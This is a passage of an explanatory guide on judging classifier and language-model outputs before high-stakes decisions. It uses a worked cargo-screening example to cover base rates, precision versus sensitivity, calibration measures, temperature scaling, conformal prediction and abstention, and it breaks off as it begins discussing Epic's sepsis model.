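# Questions to ask before relying on a model's output in a high-stakes decision

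## What does a classifier's output say, and what does it leave out?

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories, such as threat or no threat, sick or well. Customs services use classifiers to pick cargo for inspection, hospitals use them to sort scans, and law enforcement agencies use them to sort tips from the public. When the stakes are high, an analyst usually interprets the output first and reports what it supports to a decision-maker, the person with authority to open the container, treat the patient or send out a patrol. By then, often all that remains of the output is a single line, such as "flagged as high risk" or "94% confidence". Reading that line correctly requires knowing how the model arrived at it and how common the danger was to begin with.

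### From a case to a score to a label

A classifier works from numbers that describe the case. For a cargo booking, these might record the declared goods, the weight, the ports on the route and the shipper's history. The simplest way to combine them is to add up points. *Supply Chain Security* (2012), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Automated Targeting System does this. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses the system to pick out shipments for examination. Each rule in the system has a weight. When a rule finds a risk factor in the shipment's data, such as a missing address or a possible match to a known terrorist, the system adds that rule's weight to the shipment's risk score.

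CBP staff write and adjust those rules themselves. In a trained classifier a computer finds the weights, by working through past cases with known answers until the dangerous ones tend to come out high and the harmless ones low. A neural network runs the numbers through many layers of such sums, which lets it pick up combinations that nobody wrote down as a rule. A common last step squeezes the final total, z, into the range between 0 and 1:

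score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula turns a total of 0 into 0.5 and a total of 3 into about 0.95. The result is the score, the number a classifier gives a case before assigning it a category. Software often displays the score as a percentage labeled "confidence" or "probability". But the formula turns any total into a number between 0 and 1, so the fact that a score looks like a probability is no evidence that 95% of the cases scored 0.95 are dangerous. Statisticians call this match between scores and outcomes calibration, and only a check against real outcomes can establish it.

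The system assigns the label last, by flagging every case that scores above a threshold someone has set. CBP's system uses two thresholds to sort its scores into low, medium and high risk. Whoever sets a threshold, not the model, decides how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid a miss.

### What reaches the analyst

An analyst who receives only a classifier's label cannot tell a case that barely crossed the threshold from one that scored near the maximum, but the score shows that difference. A ranked list shows which cases to check first, but a container can rank first even when every container on the list is harmless.

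Classifiers increasingly produce sentences as output. In 2026 a classifier may be a specialised network built for one task, or a general language model, like those behind chatbots, instructed in plain words to choose a label. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the US Department of Homeland Security's 2025 AI inventory, describes a language model in daily use at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The commercial model, which has had no extra training on agency data, processes tips from the public and gives the analyst a short summary and a recommended case category from a fixed list. The entry lists no score among the outputs, so the results for a clear-cut tip and a borderline one can look the same. ICE has also begun using OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

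A general model writes text, and other software has to find the label in it. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) point out in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* that when this search goes wrong, it produces a wrong label that looks ordinary, with no error message. This can easily happen when a reply discusses both "dangerous" and "safe" before giving one as the answer.

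The confidence figure a language model writes in its answer also comes from a different process than a specialised network's score. A language model computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next, and a user who could see these probabilities could tell how much more likely "dangerous" was than "safe". Providers rarely show them. Ibrahim and Zaki tested 19 language models through a commercial service and got usable probabilities from none, so they added a line to the prompt asking for a confidence from 0 to 100. The model generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. The number may still be informative, but an analyst should know whether the figure on the screen is generated text or a specialised network's score.

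When language models state their confidence, they give certain numbers far more often than others, which leaves few distinct values at which to set a threshold, according to *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026). *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that stated confidence ranks cases surprisingly well but is far too coarse for fine control. Suppose an inspection team has time to open 300 containers, and the model has given 100 of them a confidence of 95 and another 400 a confidence of 90. A threshold can select 100 containers or 500, but not 300, and the model's output doesn't help the team choose among the 400. Asking the model several times and combining the answers produces finer scores, but it costs several times as much and sometimes made strong models worse. Reading the model's internal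 probabilities costs less, where the provider allows it.

"Decision models", which the company TypeSafe first sold in September 2026, avoid some of these problems. They write no text and return one option from a declared list, with a probability for every option, so extraction errors cannot occur. On 14 of 15 labelling tasks, however, Ibrahim and Zaki found TypeSafe's model less accurate than the best language model for the task, though its median cost was 44 times lower.

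A general model's output also depends on how the prompt is worded. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a prompt in several ways while keeping its meaning. Rearranging the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms moved them by about 3, which was within the noise. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) likewise found more disagreement between equivalent prompts than the roughly 20% that researchers usually tolerate between human annotators. More reassuringly, *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which rates work tasks by their exposure to automation, tested three rewordings of its prompt on 1,000 tasks, and 99.8% of the tasks stayed within one level on the scale. However, the exact level was less stable, and so was the line between "exposed" and "not exposed". A flag depends on the same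 kind of line, so stability on a broad scale offers limited reassurance to someone acting on a yes or a no. The prompt is best treated as part of the classifier, because error rates measured with one wording apply only to that wording. The analyst should keep a copy of the prompt along with the model's version.

### Ten thousand containers

The meaning of a label depends on arithmetic that is the same for every classifier, however the label came about. Suppose a port screens 10,000 shipping containers, and 100 of them hold undeclared dangerous goods that could start a fire at sea. The other 9,900 do not, and we will call them "harmless" for short.

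A container ship catches fire somewhere in the world about every 17 days, according to figures from the insurer Allianz reported in Schuler's *Containership Fire Breaks Out Every 17 Days* (2026). Allianz names misdeclared cargo, especially lithium-ion batteries and chemicals, as a major contributor. Explosions and fire aboard the Wan Hai 503 killed four crew members in June 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Tool Launched to Detect Misdeclared and Dangerous Goods in Containers* (2025), which covered the shipping industry's launch of its own screening tool that September.

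Three numbers describe the port's situation. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the thing looked for is present: 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags, here 90%. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it flags, here 5%. Every container then falls into one of four cells:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
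|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 495 harmless containers that the classifier flagged are false alarms, and the 10 dangerous ones that it passed are misses. An inspector with a flagged container wants to know the precision, the share of flagged containers that are actually dangerous, which is 90 out of 585, or 15.4%. More than five out of six flagged containers are harmless, although the classifier catches nine out of ten dangerous ones. This happens because there are 99 times as many harmless containers as dangerous ones, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

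The flag is still a good reason to open a container, though a poor reason to accuse the shipper. Inspectors who opened 585 containers at random would find about six dangerous ones, and with the classifier they find 90. Of the 9,415 containers without a flag, 10 are dangerous, or 0.1%, which is a tenth of the rate among all containers.

People often swap sensitivity and precision because their definitions sound alike. At the invented port, 90% of dangerous containers get a flag (sensitivity), but only 15.4% of flagged containers are dangerous (precision). GAO's 2012 audit confuses the two for one of CBP's performance measures. The summary describes the measure as the percentage of high-risk shipments that contain a threat, which is precision. The body defines it as the percentage of threat-bearing shipments that the system had scored as high risk, which is sensitivity.

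### When the base rate changes

Bayes' rule, a theorem from the eighteenth century, gives the general formula. Write D for "dangerous" and F for "flagged", and read P(D | F) as the probability that a container is dangerous given that the classifier has flagged it:

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / [P(F | D) × P(D) + P(F | not D) × P(not D)]

P(F | D) is the sensitivity, P(F | not D) the false positive rate and P(D) the base rate. With the port's figures:

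P(D | F) = 0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 = 15.4%

The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Before screening, the odds that a container is dangerous are 1 to 99. A dangerous container is 18 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one (90% against 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 18. The odds become 18 to 99, which is again a probability of 15.4%.

The chance that a flagged container is dangerous depends on the traffic as well as the classifier, because the traffic sets the starting odds that the classifier's factor of 18 multiplies. Suppose the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, is used at a port where only 10 containers in 10,000 are dangerous. A flag raises the odds of danger from 1:999 to 18:999, so precision falls to 1.8%. Inspectors there would open about 509 containers to find nine dangerous ones.

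| Base rate | Dangerous and flagged | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 66.7% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | 95.0% |

An analyst therefore needs a base rate for the cases at hand, and the most readily available figure may be the wrong one. Authorities in seven countries inspected 93,079 cargo units in 2025 and found deficiencies in 9,645 of them, or 10.36% (Schuler, *One in Ten Inspected Cargo Units Found With Safety Deficiencies*, 2026). That is not a base rate for undeclared dangerous goods, because the deficiencies include wrong labels and badly secured loads. Using it in Bayes' rule would give the port's classifier a precision of 67.5%, more than four times the true figure. Schuler also warns against treating the 10.36% as a failure rate for containers in general, since it covers only the units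 that seven governments inspected and reported. Where inspectors open containers because something already looked wrong, they will also find deficiencies at a higher rate than in cargo as a whole.

The reliable way to learn a base rate is to open containers at random, whether or not the classifier flagged them. This is slow when the danger is rare. At the invented port, inspectors who opened 1,000 unflagged containers would expect to find about one dangerous container that the classifier had missed.

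### Why "95% accurate" is no answer

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier labels correctly. At the invented port, it correctly flags 90 containers and correctly passes 9,405, for a total of 9,495 out of 10,000, so a vendor could honestly advertise the product as 95% accurate. Only 15.4% of the flagged containers are dangerous, but a decision-maker who hears the vendor's figure may well conclude that a flagged container is 95% likely to be dangerous.

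The decision-maker also can't tell from the accuracy figure that inspectors will have to open 585 containers, or that ten dangerous ones will be shipped. The figure is nearly the same for a port where two-thirds of flags are correct as for one where fewer than 2% are. A program that flagged nothing would easily score higher, at 99%, because it would be right about all 9,900 harmless containers, but it would miss every dangerous one.

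The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examines the same problem in lie detectors. It describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, who take a test better than any polygraph is likely to be. With the threshold set to catch most of the spies, eight of the ten fail, along with 1,598 loyal employees. With the threshold set to protect loyal employees, only 39 of them fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The second setting labels over 99.5% of the employees correctly, against 84% for the first, but lets four times as many spies through.

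A report on a classifier should give counts instead of accuracy. For the port, it might read: "Out of 10,000 containers like these, we expect 585 flags. About 90 of the flagged containers will hold undeclared dangerous goods. About ten more containers with such goods will pass without a flag." Calculating these counts requires the classifier's sensitivity, its false positive rate and the base rate. *How to be an Astute User of Artificial Intelligence* (Bourne, Calder, Coates and colleagues, 2025), a short guide for policymakers, has a checklist that includes whether anyone has quantified a tool's false positives and false negatives. If nobody has, the analyst cannot calculate the counts and should tell the decision-maker so.

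### "Resembles" is not "is"

All of this arithmetic assumes that "dangerous" means the same thing in the table as it does to the decision-maker, but often the meanings differ slightly. A trained classifier measures how closely a case resembles past cases that someone marked as dangerous. The decision depends on what is inside this container, and the model may have had no information about that.

Shipping lines now share a screening tool that scans millions of bookings for keywords, trade patterns and other indicators of risk, according to the World Shipping Council, the trade body behind it. In one case that Schuler relates, the tool flagged a shipment described only as "hand tools", which turned out to contain power tools with lithium-ion batteries. The flag was useful, but the tool had scanned only the booking, and the same description would fit a crate of hammers. Someone had to find out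 what the shipment contained to know whether the flag was right. The Council also credits the tool with keeping thousands of potentially dangerous shipments out of the supply chain. Because those shipments were only potentially dangerous, the count may include false alarms, and it doesn't show how many there were or how many dangerous shipments the tool missed.

CBP's risk scores have the same gap. Some of the system's rules check whether a shipment's data are complete, so part of the score measures paperwork. Customs officers told GAO that they might look into a medium-risk score and trace it to a clerical error. At all six targeting units GAO visited, officers treated the score as a starting point and based their decision on further research. They had to review every medium-risk and high-risk shipment, and hold the high-risk ones for examination unless that research explained the risk away.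 They could also choose to examine shipments with low scores.

The same gap affects the error rates. CBP built the system to find terrorist weapons, but as of 2012 nobody had ever found one in a cargo container, so the agency had no true positives against which to measure sensitivity. It counted other finds as stand-ins, and its officials conceded that the resulting rates might not reflect how well the system would detect a real threat. A sensitivity of 90% for smuggled cigarettes, for example, would be very weak evidence of how well the system detects bombs. CBP still targets cargo with the system, and GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) found that the Department of Homeland Security had not fully assessed whether its wider approach to securing ships and cargo works.

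The guide by Bourne and colleagues also includes the question of which features of the data the tool actually uses, and whether they are the ones the user cares about. An analyst can answer this in the report with two sentences instead of the usual one. The first states what the model did: "The classifier flagged this booking because it resembles earlier bookings that hid dangerous goods." The second states what is known about the cargo itself: "Nobody has opened the container." With both sentences, a decision-maker can see that the flag supports an inspection, but that refusing the cargo or prosecuting the shipper would need a different kind of evidence.

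Before relying on a flag, a decision-maker also has to ask how far to trust the stated confidence, in what conditions the model fails, what its training data lacked, and whether its inputs are correct and current. They have to ask how much time there is and whether a human reviewer would catch an error. They also have to ask at what probability to act, how much risk of error is acceptable, and who may accept that risk. Other questions are how the answers should reach the person deciding and what to settle before anyone acts.

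## How far can the stated confidence be trusted?

An analyst can read a score as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated at every level, meaning that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are positive, about 30% of those scored 0.3, and so on. A single container can't show whether the classifier is calibrated, because the container is either dangerous or harmless. To check, the analyst needs many cases with known answers, grouped by score.

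### A reliability table for the port

Suppose the port flags every container that scores above 0.5, and that inspectors have for once opened all 10,000. Grouping the containers by score gives a reliability table:

| Score | Containers | Average score | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 60 | 0.95 | 36 | 60% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 125 | 0.80 | 30 | 24% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 400 | 0.60 | 24 | 6% |
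| 0.5 or below | 9,415 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.1% |

The top three rows contain the port's 585 flagged containers, 90 of which are dangerous. The scores rank the containers well, since the share of dangerous ones falls steeply from row to row, but they are far too high as probabilities. If they were accurate, we would expect 397 of the flagged containers to be dangerous, more than four times the true number. A score of around 0.6 should mean that a container is more likely than not to be dangerous, but 376 of the 400 containers with that score are harmless.

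"Confidence" can also mean the probability that the chosen label is right, whichever label that is. A container with a score of 0.02 might then appear as "harmless, 98% confidence". Most research on language models uses the word this way, so an analyst should find out which meaning the software uses.

### Two summary figures

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps in a reliability table, weighting each band of scores by the number of cases in it:

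ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share positive in band b − average score in band b|

For the port this is 0.006 × 0.35 + 0.0125 × 0.56 + 0.04 × 0.54 + 0.9415 × 0.019, or about 0.049, an average gap of five percentage points. The average is this small only because 94% of the containers sit in the bottom row, where the gap is two points. Among the flagged containers, which inspectors will act on, the average gap is 52 points. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also suggests looking at the largest gap in any band, which at the port is 56 points.

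The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a dangerous container and 0 for a harmless one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. A harmless container scored at 0.95 adds 0.9025 to the sum, while a dangerous one with the same score adds 0.0025. If every container had its row's average score, the port's Brier score would be 0.024. Giving all 10,000 containers the base rate of 1% would produce 0.010, so by this measure the port's scores are worse than no screening. Replacing each score with the share in the last column of the table lowers the Brier score to 0.007. Like an accuracy figure, a Brier score means little without such comparisons when the danger is rare.

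### Calibrated, and still misleading

A program that gives every container a score of 1% is perfectly calibrated at the port, with an ECE of zero, but it doesn't help anyone choose which container to open. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE toward zero this way, by always predicting the average. Ibrahim and Zaki found something similar when they tested a small open decision model. Its median ECE was 0.128, better than the 0.157 of TypeSafe's commercial model, but its confidence was almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones.

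A different measure, the AUROC, captures that ability to separate. At the port, it is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous container scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The program that always answers 1% gets 0.5, the same as a coin flip, and the port's badly inflated scores get about 0.94. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show that they are all too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had an OpenAI model estimate its own odds of settling open conjectures in geometry, and then let it try. The AUROC was 0.714, so the odds were a fair guide to which problems to attempt first, but that figure doesn't show whether the model settled about 60% of the conjectures to which it gave a 60% chance.

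Scores that are well calibrated overall can also be wrong for particular groups of cases. Suppose the port corrects its scores so that the 125 containers in the second row now show 24%, which is right on average. Fifty of them came through freight agents, and 25 of those (50%) are dangerous. The other 75 came directly from manufacturers, and five of those (about 7%) are dangerous. The 24% score is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

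*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the starker example of a model that answers every question with 80% confidence and gets 80% right, but makes all its errors by confusing minutes with hours. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every mistake.

### Overconfident networks and a simple correction

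Concern about calibration grew after Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer image classifier of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one from 2016. The newer network made fewer errors, but its expected calibration error (ECE) on a standard set of images in 100 categories was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the older one. Training rewards a network for putting a high probability on the right label. Once the network gets nearly all its training cases right, it can improve its training score further only by raising its confidence, and it stays that confident on new cases, where it is less accurate. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved this explanation, but they observed a pattern consistent with it. Late in training, the large network's error rate fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

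Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's total z by a number T before the formula squeezes it into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing the model's total score by a number, T, before converting it to a probability. With T = 2, a total of 3 gives 0.82 instead of 0.95. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of cases with known answers that the model has not trained on. Scaling doesn't change the order of the cases or the most likely label. Adjusting this one number cut one large network's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 16.5% to 1.3%.

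Temperature scaling would not correct the port's scores, however. Dividing by T moves a score of 0.6 toward 0.5 but never below it, and the true figure for that row is 6%. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds a constant to the total. Subtracting 2.5 from every total would change the averages of the top three rows to 61%, 25% and 11%, which are much closer to the true figures. An error of about this size would occur if 11% of the containers in the training data had been dangerous, compared with 1% at the port.

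Not all later image models have this problem. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent ones stayed far better calibrated on altered and unfamiliar images than older networks did, and that one family was underconfident even on those images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the designs best calibrated on familiar images were also the best calibrated on a range of unfamiliar ones. An analyst therefore can't tell whether a network's confidence is too high, or by how much, without testing it.

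### What a language model's stated confidence is worth

Developers of language models rarely publish such tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did include them, and showed that training on human feedback had made calibration worse. Most benchmarks also reward confident guessing, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

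In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), outside researchers Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that Michael and colleagues point out is also found in people. In one task, the models guessed how long a person of a given age and sex would live. On average they stated a 34% chance that their guess was within one year of the truth, when life tables put the real chance at 10%. For a guess within 20 years they stated 81%, and the real chance was 92%. An analyst is most likely to consult the confidence figure when the case is hard, which is when the figure tends to be too high.

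*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares 15 models with a person. Its 200 multiple-choice questions were kept private so that no model could have trained on them. Some required calculation or spatial reasoning, others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and 50 were practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered the whole set three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 0.105.

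That is a tie, since the models' scores varied by more than 0.002 from run to run. One volunteer also can't represent people in general. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well, and both models were more accurate than the volunteer. On ECE, which compares only confidence with results, the volunteer's 0.053 was better than any model's. Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 that a program would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367, although it is newer than the Gemini 2.5 versions that beat it.

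Ibrahim and Zaki's labeling tasks are closer to an analyst's work. Among the language models they tested, three Claude models had the lowest median ECEs, between 0.066 and 0.075. TypeSafe's decision model, whose maker advertises calibrated decisions, came next at 0.157, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had 0.233. So the confidence a model states in text can be better calibrated than probabilities from a system built to supply them. With bands of equal size, however, the Claude models' lead shrank, and one fell slightly behind TypeSafe's model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a similar difference between vendors. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

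These averages still don't transfer from one task to the next. When TypeSafe's model judged empathy in conversations between people supporting each other, it gave 78% of the items a confidence of 0.9 or more. It was right on 38% of those, about what always choosing the most common label would have achieved. Ibrahim and Zaki had expected the model to be poorly calibrated on Indian English dialect, but it was the best calibrated of all the models on that task. They recommend checking confidence against a small set of known answers for each new labeling task.

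A single confidence figure is even harder to use when the output is a paragraph. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) point out in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* that one of an answer's four claims may be wrong, and a confidence of 70% in the whole answer doesn't identify which. They split answers into separate claims and scored each one. With GPT-4o, this gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.006 on trivia questions, but 0.412 on questions built around popular misconceptions, where the model was fluently and confidently wrong.

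### Repairing a score, and checking the repair

Dey and colleagues divide a score's squared error into three parts: chance in the outcome itself, information that the score leaves out, and a wrong translation from score to probability. Recalibration can fix only the translation. In their example of the model that confuses minutes with hours, suppose the stated confidence had been 90% instead of 80%. Correcting it to 80% lowers the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 comes from not knowing which questions involve the confusion, and adjusting the score cannot remove it.

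One method adjusts a model's confidence scores for a new kind of case before anyone knows the right answers there. It trains a second model on older cases to predict whether each new answer is correct, then adjusts the original scores to fit those predictions. In tests on two small language models, this lowered squared error by 5% to 16% compared with a correction based on the older cases alone. Using the second model's predictions directly worked even better, since they contain information that a single repaired score leaves out.

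Dey and colleagues use a kind of bet to decide whether to adopt a repair. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and takes fresh cases with known answers. The stake grows when the repaired score comes closer to the truth than the old one, and shrinks when it does worse. The tester adopts the repair only if the stake reaches 20, because a repair that is no better has at most a 5% chance of ever getting there.

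Recalibrating a model can make its probabilities more accurate and still lead to worse decisions. In one test, a rule accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 and sent the rest to a reviewer. Recalibration lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted fell from 73% to zero. Anyone who recalibrates a model has to set its thresholds again.

### Doubt that more data can remove, and doubt that it can't

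A model that predicts whether shipping containers are dangerous can score two of them 0.5 for different reasons. Suppose the port has opened 1,000 containers with bookings just like the first one's, and 500 were dangerous. Another 10,000 such records would leave the score at 0.5. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however many past cases the model learns from. The second container's booking describes a product the port has never handled, so its 0.5 reflects only a lack of examples. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and which more data may remove.

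A score of 0.5 doesn't show this difference, even though the two containers need different responses. For the first, someone has to get a new kind of information, for instance by X-raying or opening it. For the second, records from another port that has handled the product may be enough.

Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025) shows that a model's own limitations can count as either, depending on whether the definition allows for switching to a better kind of model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes dropping both terms and starting from the decision and the consequences of each error. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) keeps the terms but separates out a kind of ignorance that more data from the same source cannot remove. For example, if port inspectors open only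 the containers a classifier flags, ten more years of their records will contain nothing about the dangerous containers it passes. Opening a modest number of containers at random would start to fill that gap. An analyst can avoid the terminology by asking whether the score would change with more cases of the same kind, cases from somewhere else, or a closer look at this one.

### From a score to a set of labels

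Conformal prediction provides a guarantee even when a model's scores are badly calibrated. It replaces the single label and its percentage with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the standard method, which takes a few lines of code.

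Suppose the port adds a second classifier that suggests whether a flagged container holds batteries, chemicals, charcoal or harmless goods. It gives each category a score, and the four scores add up to 1.

1. The port takes 499 flagged containers that inspectors have opened and that the model did not train on.
2. For each one, it computes 1 minus the score that the model gave to the true contents. If a container held batteries and the model gave batteries 0.70, the result is 0.30. High values mean that the model was badly wrong.
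3. It sorts the 499 values from low to high and picks the one at position (499 + 1) × 0.90 = 450. Say that this value is 0.80.
4. For each new flagged container, it lists every category that scores at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

A container with scores of 0.48 for harmless goods, 0.31 for batteries, 0.15 for chemicals and 0.06 for charcoal gets the set "harmless or batteries", while one with 0.93 for harmless goods gets "harmless" alone. The size of the set shows how far the model has narrowed down the possible contents.

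The guarantee comes from ranking the new container's value, which nobody knows yet, among the 499 old ones. If the new container is a case like the others, its value is equally likely to land at any of the 500 positions, so the chance that it is among the lowest 450 is 90%. Whenever it is, the set includes the true contents. Poor scores make the sets long and unhelpful, but the sets still contain the right answer just as often.

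The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the old and new containers together would make no difference. That condition would fail if a new trade route opened, if smugglers changed what they declared, or if the 499 containers had been chosen because they looked suspicious.

The 90% is also an average over all containers, which is a serious weakness at the port. Of the 585 flagged containers, 495 are harmless. If the sets were right for all of those but only 32 of the 90 dangerous ones, they would be right for 527 out of 585, or 90%. The guarantee would hold even though the sets for the other 58 dangerous containers left out what was inside. Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can promise 90% for each case without further assumptions.

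You can guarantee 90% for each category by running the procedure separately on past containers of each kind, if there are enough examples. With fewer than nine past cases of charcoal, the formula in step 3 gives a position past the end of the list, so charcoal has to go into every set. The number of past cases also affects the overall guarantee. With 1,000 cases, the share of sets that contain the right answer will usually be between 88% and 92%, and with fewer it can fall further from 90% in either direction.

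### When the model passes the case to a person

A prediction set with two labels is a reason to ask someone. Many systems use a simpler form of this called abstention, which leaves cases with middling scores unclassified and passes them to a person. The share of cases the model still classifies is called its coverage. In conformal prediction, coverage instead means the share of sets that contain the right label. When a model abstains more often, it is usually more accurate on the cases it does classify.

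Abstention removes a model's uncertain errors but not its confident ones. The port's classifier makes 505 errors, ten of them misses. If it abstains whenever the score is between 0.5 and 0.9, inspectors take 525 containers and the classifier decides the other 94.75% of the traffic, with only 34 errors. But those 34 include all ten misses, because the missed containers had scores too low to trigger abstention.

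The same cutoff also means different things for different models. Ibrahim and Zaki recorded how many texts each model labeled with a confidence of at least 0.9, and how often it was right on those. The figures are for the median task:

| Model | Share of texts at 0.9 or above | Accuracy on those texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26% | 86% |
| TypeSafe's decision model | 38% | 82% |
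| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86% | 64% |

If an office replaced one of these models with another and kept its rule of accepting labels at 90% confidence, its errors could rise from one in 20 accepted labels to more than one in three.

Abstention is least reliable on cases unlike anything in the training data, which are the ones that most need a person's judgment. The formula for the score doesn't account for how familiar a case is. Suppose a model was trained on bookings that shippers had amended at most three times, and learned to add 1 to its total for each amendment. For a booking with ten amendments, perhaps caused by a software fault, the model adds 10. If the total was otherwise 0, this raises the score from 0.5 to 0.99995, even though the training data contained no such booking. A classifier with fixed categories also has to divide its probability among them, even when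 none fits.

Recalibrating a model on familiar cases doesn't help much with unfamiliar ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. Temperature scaling worked on clear images like those used to set it, but under moderately heavy cloud one model's expected calibration error was 0.400 without the correction and 0.403 with it. A different final layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, at similar accuracy, so changing a model's design can help when temperature scaling doesn't. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) also found no benefit from temperature scaling on degraded images, and explains that rescaling can't create a signal that the scores don't contain. Such differences between the cases a model was tested on and those it now meets, known as distribution shift, are among the main reasons models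 fail in use.

### What to ask for

An analyst who has to relay a confidence figure should ask for a reliability table like the port's, with the number of cases and the number of positives in every band. An ECE or a Brier score alone can look good even when the stated confidence is unreliable. The cases should be recent and local, and run through the same version of the model, with the same prompt if it is a language model. They should also include a random sample of unflagged cases, or the lowest band will be empty.

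The table should then be split by the groups that matter to the decision, such as type of shipper, route or kind of cargo. It is best to choose the groups before looking at the results, because with enough groups, some will look bad by chance. Rows with few containers give less precise estimates. If 36 of 60 containers were dangerous, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 71%. With 18 of 30, that range widens to about 42% to 75%. Containers from the same shipment tend to be right or wrong together, so 60 containers from five shipments are much weaker evidence than 60 from 60 different shipments.

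When nobody can supply such a table, the scores may still be useful for deciding which containers to open first, if there is evidence that they rank cases well. In that case the analyst should report the ranking and leave out the percentage.

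## In what conditions does the model fail?

The port's classifier flags 90% of dangerous containers and 5% of harmless ones, but those rates come from one port over one period and may be quite different for other traffic. A developer's own figures are also likely to be too good, because developers usually test a model on cases held back from the same records it learned from. External validation avoids this by testing the model on data from a place, time or population that its developer did not use. One hospital alarm shows how much the results can differ.

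### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague, so hospitals want software that spots cases before doctors do. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use patient-record software from Epic Systems, which also supplies a model that predicts sepsis. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

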